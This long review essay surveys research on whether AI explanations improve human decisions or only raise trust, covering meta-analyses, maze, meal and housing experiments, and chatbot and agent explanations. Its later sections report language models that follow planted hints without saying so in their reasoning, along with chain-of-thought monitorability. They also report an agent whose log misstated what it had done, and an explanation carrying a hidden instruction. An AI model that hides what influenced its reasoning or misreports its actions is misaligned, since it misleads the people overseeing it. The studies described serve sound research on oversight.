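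To isolate what explanations add, researchers need to compare people who get an AI's advice and explanations with people who get only the advice. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison using the few studies then available and found an effect of 0.07, which was not statistically significant. They estimated that the true effect in another study could be between −0.59 and 0.74, so they could not rule out a substantial benefit or substantial harm.

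*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) drew on 27 articles instead of nine. People who had an AI with explanations did considerably better than people with no AI, with an effect size of 0.52. But compared with people who had the same kind of advice without explanations, the effect size was only 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore came from the AI's predictions. A company that tested its explained system only against unaided staff might easily credit the explanations with the whole gain.

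An effect of 0.09 is very small in practice. In the beer experiment, individual accuracy in the group shown confidence scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy there by less than half a percentage point, or about one extra correct answer for every four or five people who each judged 50 reviews.

Even this may overstate how much explanations help. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not say how they had assigned participants to groups or if they dropped some afterwards. Explanations seemed to help less in studies with a lower risk of bias. Their effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant.

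The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. When Haag removed five unusual results, the overall effect was still only 0.10, and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

Explanations can change people's behaviour even when their average effect on accuracy is small. In the worked example, the explanations changed nine of the user's decisions but lowered the score by only one. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show almost no effect, even though the user had become much more likely to accept a wrong answer.

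### More trust, but little more accuracy

Explanations seem to increase trust more than they improve decisions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak by the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it moderate. Differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

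Even so, explanations probably affect trust more than accuracy. If half the people in an experiment received explanations and half did not, a correlation of 0.19 with trust would correspond to an effect size of about 0.4, over four times Haag's 0.09 for accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies. Also, 60 of the 90 trust studies relied mainly on questionnaires, and a person who likes a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy. But the difference is consistent with explanations persuading people more than they inform them.

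As Renftle and colleagues pointed out, people may also trust a system because of who is behind it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents the carbon footprint of their travel. Participants appreciated the details of how the software calculated the footprint, but they trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. This may be a sensible reason to trust a project, but it would not help anyone notice a miscalculated footprint.

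Extra trust is most harmful when the AI is wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of them saw SHAP explanations with the AI's recommendations. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. Over the twelve cars, participants following the AI switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times.

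Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude tended to accept more wrong advice. Among people who rated the AI's competence and responsibility similarly, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice. But this reduction was smaller than the increase associated with the two attitudes, so people who found the AI more transparent accepted more wrong advice overall.

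Explanations could plausibly mislead people in this way, but the experiment does not prove that they do. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but could not assign the attitudes, which may have had other causes. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and accepting wrong advice was about 0.1, too weak to rule out chance with 200 people.

### Tasks and users outside the experiments

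These results come mostly from classification tasks, in which people choose between a few fixed answers. Haag included only such tasks, and most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected used them too. In the few experiments where people created something, such as text or an image, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (an effect of 0.19), but there were too few results to be sure. Haag also excluded studies in which people saw an explanation only after deciding, to help them learn for the next case. Explanations might be more useful for learning than for making the current decision.

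The sessions were also short, lasting about 13 minutes for the beer or book reviews and about 14 for the cars. A radiologist who uses the same system every day for a year has time to learn where it goes wrong, perhaps with the help of its explanations. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation.

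Most of the AI systems were old or simulated. The beer experiment used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and 65 of the 370 effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis came from experiments where researchers simulated the AI. Atf and Lewis focused on systems that do not generate text, so their result may not hold for chatbots that explain their own answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when the AI outperformed its users, and more human-AI pairs will meet that condition if newer systems outperform their users on more tasks.

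Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, a few rare errors can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person who catches them even if the person and the AI together make more mistakes overall. In the worked example, the explanations lowered the score by only one case, because the user let five more of the AI's errors through but avoided four other mistakes. If the five errors were missed cancers and the four avoided mistakes were false alarms, the explanations would have done far more harm than the score shows.

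## When does an explanation help a user?

Explanations add little to users' accuracy on average, but a few experiments have found a clear benefit. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the benefit depends on whether users can check the AI's answer, others on whether checking is worth the effort or whether users ever find out that the AI was wrong. Others think the AI's recommendation hinders users and should be left out.

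### Whether the user can check the answer

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user can only believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a user decide only as far as it allows this kind of check. Fok and Weld compare the maze to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it may take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

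Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and explains that age and earlier arrests counted most. The user learns what influenced the prediction but cannot check whether it is correct, because the outcome is not yet known and depends partly on things nobody has recorded.

The same kind of explanation may let a user check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that states this, the user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user can't verify the answer from the highlight alone, because the reviewer may still call the film terrible in the last line.

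Fok and Weld tabulated 29 cases from published experiments. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so without explanations, when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores, as with Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews. The pair also beat both partners in the remaining five, which were the only cases where Fok and Weld thought the explanation let people check the answer. One was a maze task and four involved answering questions. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the cases themselves after the results had appeared. They also regard checkability as a matter of degree, so deciding which cases count as checkable takes some judgement.

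Even a poor AI is useful if people can check its answers. Suppose a person sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and an AI manages only 10%. If the explanations always let the person tell whether the AI is right, the person can accept its correct answers and do the rest alone, reaching 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82%. The explanations would not have to be faithful to how the AI reached its answers. In a maze, for example, a path that leads to the exit is a good answer even if the AI found the exit another way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may teach users about an AI's abilities over time, but they consider checkability more important for a single decision.

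Feature attributions sometimes help by exposing an obvious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, because an AI often makes mistakes for credible reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and then the user may reject a correct answer. Attributions can also direct users to facts they can check, such as a missed payment on a loan applicant's record, but this account tends to overlook that use.

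The usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on whether the AI turns out to be right, which also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under this definition following the AI was appropriate in one case but not in the other, though the loan officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the user follows an AI that is expected to do better than the user.

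### Whether checking is worth the effort

People who can check an AI's answer do not always do so. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose a worker earns 50 cents for each correct answer and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns the worker 40 cents per answer on average and takes no effort. Perfect checking earns 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the worker values the effort at less than 10 cents. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking adds only a fifth of a cent and is hardly worth the effort. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

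Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The researchers simulated an AI whose accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, with 50 squares to a side, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had expected a benefit on medium mazes too.

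The other studies directly changed the effort of checking an answer or the reward for getting it right. When the AI wrote its path out as a list ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

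Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that this is why explanations did not reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Judging a review may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, while the written arguments for the law school questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, but the maze explanations were unusually good because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A SHAP chart for a wrong prediction may look much like a chart for a right one, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot always tell from such charts whether a prediction is correct.

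### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose, and psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals.

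In the ordinary versions, the AI's advice and explanation appeared immediately. One forcing design made people choose before seeing the advice and then let them revise their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
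|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost about as much accuracy on the meals the AI got right as they gained on the ones it got wrong. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

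Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the ordinary ones. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but these differences could be due to chance. Both fell mainly among people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called *need for cognition*. Their trust was 3.56 with the forcing designs and 3.89 without, and their willingness to use the system was 3.44 compared with 3.75. They also benefited most, following 57% of the AI's errors instead of 77%. Among the other participants, neither the ratings nor overreliance changed significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

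*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and concludes that explanations are often not enough to prevent overreliance on AI. It recommends explanations that prompt people to verify the AI's advice independently.

But people who decide first may still ignore the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. For some participants, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed a standard attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

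In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time, but it makes people least attentive when they and the AI have made the same mistake and an explanation would be their only warning.

### Finding out when the AI was wrong

A user who cannot check a particular answer may still learn from experience when to doubt the AI. For example, a loan officer might notice that the system is often wrong when its explanation gives an applicant's short time in their current job as a main reason. To learn this, the officer must see the explanations and also find out which borrowers repaid.

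Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for evidence of such learning in the 74 studies that contained Vaccaro and colleagues' 106 experiments. Most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave feedback on the correct answers.

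Berger and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with the better of the two partners alone. When people received explanations without feedback, the pairs did worse, with an effect size of −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11, from 148 results). When people received both, the pairs tended to do better, with an effect size of 0.30, but this estimate is much less certain. It is based on only 24 results, and its interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

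This evidence is correlational, because none of the 74 studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to. The studies with feedback may also have had easier tasks, or an AI whose accuracy was closer to people's. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, each time allowing for one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That is reassuring, but a combination of characteristics could still explain the result, as could characteristics missing from the data.

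Another limitation is that the effect sizes measure whether a pair beat the better partner, which could happen without any help from the explanations. In the beer-review experiment, for example, people received feedback, and the pairs outperformed either partner alone with or without explanations.

An experiment could test whether explanations help people learn, and whether that depends on feedback, by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. All four groups would practise on the same cases with the same AI, then take a final test without feedback. Suppose the group with both scored 84%, the group with only feedback 80%, the group with only explanations 79%, and the group with neither 80%. Explanations would then have raised scores by four percentage points with feedback and lowered them by one without it. The researchers should also report scores separately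 for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, to show whether people had learned to spot errors or had merely become more willing to agree with the AI.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the problem starts when an AI recommends an option. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Most AI advice resembles Bluster's, and Miller thinks it makes people fixate on one option. Experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence for and against each. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, would support that process. It is meant for fairly important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

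Only three of more than 100 people in the audience at a talk by Miller said they preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would use at work, since in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment the people who most enjoyed thinking liked the more demanding designs less. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

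Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software calculated a *weight of evidence* for each feature of a house:

weight = log (probability of the feature if the option is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

For example, suppose half of high-priced houses are very well built, but only an eighth of the others are. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm gives good construction a weight of about 1.4 in favor of a high price. If a tenth of high-priced houses are old, compared with four-tenths of the others, the ratio is a quarter and the weight of age is about −1.4. For an old but very well-built house, the two weights cancel out.

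One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation, as Miller proposed. Everyone stated how likely they thought each price was. Le and colleagues scored the answers with a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

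| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

People who saw the evidence for all prices scored best and took no longer than the others. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on the model less. Over 100 such houses, showing all the evidence instead of a recommendation would lead people to agree with about ten fewer wrong answers and about three fewer right ones. If the model were right on 90 of the 100 houses and people behaved the same way, they would agree with two fewer wrong answers and six fewer right ones. The evidence can also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, it pointed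 strongly to a medium price for one house when the right answer was high, and everyone who saw the evidence for all prices chose medium.

A second test was less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative group could click buttons to see SHAP evidence for and against a high income. Its average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of five groups, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people without AI. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and luck affected the scores a good deal because each person judged only four cases. The results do not support evaluative AI, but they do not show that it is harmful either.

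### Which explanations people look for

Only 63% of Kornowicz's evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was already on the screen, which may be one reason the results differed. Anyone designing a system that relies on people asking for evidence needs some idea of when they will ask.

According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), which draws on psychology, people seek information if they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more, but they often judge these benefits badly. Someone using an AI for financial planning may skip the section on its limitations because it would make them anxious. Another user may keep asking why a system forecasts a bad outcome, hoping to prevent it, even though the outcome depends on things beyond their control. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks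 may think they already know how it works and stop reading its explanations.

The paper presents no data of its own, but Spillner and colleagues' results fit part of its account, since people spent less time on advice that matched what they already thought. The account also adds the user's motivation to the comparison of costs and benefits. A clearer explanation is easier to check, but that will not help a user who does not want to hear about the risks or sees no reason to look.

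### Where the accounts disagree

All of these ideas except Miller's fit the large mazes well. The highlighted path let people check the answer easily, and they had reason to look because they could not easily solve the maze themselves. They had also learned during training whether their answers were right. Miller's view fits less well because people saw a recommendation before they checked, yet those who saw the blue path rejected every wrong one. Seeing a recommendation first does not necessarily lead people to accept it if its errors are obvious.

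The accounts differ more over predictions such as whether a student will drop out. If effort is the main obstacle, people should use explanations better when they study them for longer. If the explanation cannot settle the question, more reading may only make the advice more persuasive. Spillner and colleagues' results favour the second view. People took about four times as long to make their final choice with a written explanation as with none. Those without experience of AI who saw the written explanation switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 77% of cases, but also switched from a right answer to its wrong one in 73%. These figures come from a small part of an exploratory analysis, so they are suggestive at best.

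The participants in that study received no feedback after each case, so they could not learn which explanations tended to accompany errors. Berger and colleagues found some signs of such learning in three studies that had published results for each case. Over time, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if the task gave them informative signals. With feedback, users might therefore learn to treat some explanations as warnings, even when those explanations don't prove whether the AI is right in a single case, provided the AI's errors follow a pattern that is visible in its explanations.

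Such feedback is often hard to get outside the laboratory. A radiologist may learn a biopsy result within days, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and will rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

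## What changes when an AI explains itself in words?

A language model usually gives reasons for its answers even if nobody asks. When a user asks whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, a chatbot typically answers and then lists the years. The model that produced the answer also writes the explanation, in ordinary language, whereas a separate method produces a SHAP chart.

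An AI's explanation in words can be a reason why its answer is correct, or a report of how the model reached it. Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot, adds that the branch manager is inclined to refuse, and asks for a recommendation. The chatbot recommends refusal and cites a missed payment. The officer can look up the payment and decide how much it matters, so the reason is useful whatever happened inside the model. But if the chatbot would have recommended approval without the remark about the manager, then the remark changed the recommendation, even though the missed payment is a true and relevant reason. The officer may not need to know this, but a developer looking for a fault does, and so does an applicant who suspects that the bank did not judge the case on its merits.

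Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend treating a model's explanations of itself as arguments for people to judge. In a hospital, the model might give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, much as Miller proposed. They also suggest using language models to put the results of more faithful methods into plain words, provided that something checks the wording, as in the system that rewrote SHAP scores for patients. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for arguments a user can check, since the officer can safely act on a missed payment that is in the records. But the claim is right for anyone who wants to repair the model or predict what it will do next.

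### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Many people mistake an AI's explanation of why an answer is right for a description of how it reached that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

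Each participant answered three questions. Participants accepted ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, but gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Over both rounds, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. Some became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

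Kim and colleagues then tested the effects of explanations, sources and contradictions in an experiment with 308 American adults, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real models. Theta was wrong half the time, and the researchers didn't tell participants when. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

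| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came alone, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they had in several of the earlier experiments with highlighted words and charts. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation, compared with 28% if it did.

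Adding sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because more careful participants were more likely to do so. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source a chatbot cites.

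Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, as with the path through a wall in the maze experiments.

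Here too, the best format depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have got 69% right with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both.

### Features that persuade and features that inform

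If some explanations accompany right answers more often than others, skilled users might learn to recognise those explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents built on various language models. In one part of the game, a team agreed on a guess. It then saw guesses from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

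The teams' first guesses were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Picking an agent at random would have been right 59% of the time, and always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have been right 78% of the time. The teams therefore showed clear synergy, on questions written to suit the different strengths of people and AI. But every team saw explanations, so the result does not show how much the explanations helped. When players revised a guess, the researcher who coded the recordings attributed about 55% of the decisions to agreement between the two agents, 35% to the players' own knowledge and only 4% to an explanation.

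Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right. The best predictor was how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy), followed by citing specific clues as evidence (74%) and coherent reasoning (72%). They also tested how well each feature predicted which of two explanations the players chose. The best predictor was whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), followed by its similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and the share of words it had in common with the question (63%).

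Citing clues as evidence was the only feature among the leading predictors on both lists. This overlap is weak, because the features in its group mostly predicted the players' choices little better than chance. But one team switched to a right answer because, as a player put it, "I trust [System 1's] citation more".

These are correlations. Players may have liked quotation marks because they often enclosed a clue, which would be reasonable to look for. GPT-4o, which rated understanding and coherence, may also have given higher ratings when it recognised an answer as correct. But a language model can easily add quotation marks and repeat words from the question even when its answer is wrong, so users who rely on these signs are easy to mislead.

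### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers usually test whether it is one by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
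2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports results from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

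Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 70% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and larger models were not consistently better. The rate was 79% for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% for those that cited a professor, and 36% for those that told the model it had chosen the same answer before. The loan officer's remark about the manager is most like the professor's opinion.

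DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the language model judging the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases in a different way raised the overall average from 70% to 83%. Such percentages mean little without knowing which hints and which judge were used.

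A user who reads only the final answer may learn much less. By a rough count of keywords, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning passages and in none of its answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), classified the cases individually. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so someone with access to the reasoning could have found the influence, but someone reading only the answer could not. In another 11.8%, the words appeared in neither.

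The newest results suggest that a model is less likely to follow a hint without saying so if using the hint requires computation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints stated an answer, while complex hints gave a calculation the model had to do to find it. They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when given no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to about 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them.

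One explanation is that a model often cannot do the calculation without writing it down. But the models usually wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit could disappear if developers trained models in ways that rewarded hiding it. They also cannot tell whether models ignored complex hints because they failed to work them out or because writing out the reasoning made them less inclined to follow the hints. In any case, a manager's opinion is a simple hint, so written reasoning is most likely to leave out that kind of influence.

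### Informative but incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers read too much into a hint's absence from a model's explanation. A model's computation runs through a huge number of parameters at once, and any summary in words must leave most of it out. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete, but what it includes may still have contributed to the answer.

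They tested this on three small models. They replaced each reasoning passage that the hint test had classed as unfaithful with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the reasoning had mattered to those answers. They also gave the models up to 16 attempts. The chance that at least one of the 16 mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. More attempts hardly raised that chance when the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags.

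Part of this dispute is about the word "faithful". *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts completeness as one of three requirements, so by its definition, reasoning that omits an influential hint is unfaithful. Another requirement is that the model uses its written reasoning, which researchers can test only by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

How much an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. A student who wants to understand a physics problem loses nothing if the solution doesn't mention the professor, as long as the physics is right. But for the loan applicant, the omitted remark may be the most important fact about the decision. The bank will probably send only one explanation, so it doesn't help the applicant that one of 16 attempts would have mentioned the remark.

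There is better evidence that incomplete explanations can be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model decides that one patient has heart disease and explains why, and the observer has to predict its decision about a patient who differs only in age. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

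gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers predict 70% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

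But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The observers were language models, so the study does not show how much people would learn from the same explanations. Its test is still close to the one Langer and colleagues recommended for people. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a related test, in which a model describes a change to its input that would reverse its answer, and the researchers check whether it does. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that such tests are less reliable for language models than for older models.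 The same prompt can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change the result, so one failed prediction may be only weak evidence against the explanation.

### Explanations from agents

An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as opening web pages, editing files and running programs. A user may have to approve an action, correct a mistake or take over the work, and each requires different knowledge. To approve an action, the user needs to know what it will do, whether they can undo it, and what the agent has assumed. To correct a mistake, they must first find where the work departed from what they wanted. To take over, they need to know what the agent has finished, what remains, and which results they can rely on.

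Most agents offer a trace, which is a running list of steps with comments. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It lets users edit its plan, approve important actions and take control of the browser. Participants found its trace long and repetitive, and missed small errors that made the result wrong. Ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping basket, but the basket contained only two.

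The researchers next tested three kinds of summary on twelve people, who had to judge whether the agent's answer to a question was right. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a list of the task's requirements that showed how the agent had dealt with each. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and the flowchart made this more likely.

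A final study, again with twelve people, tested a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display (effect size 0.65), but their accuracy was not meaningfully better (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the original display that the agent was right (0.85). The samples are small, but as in the trust studies, confidence rose more than accuracy.

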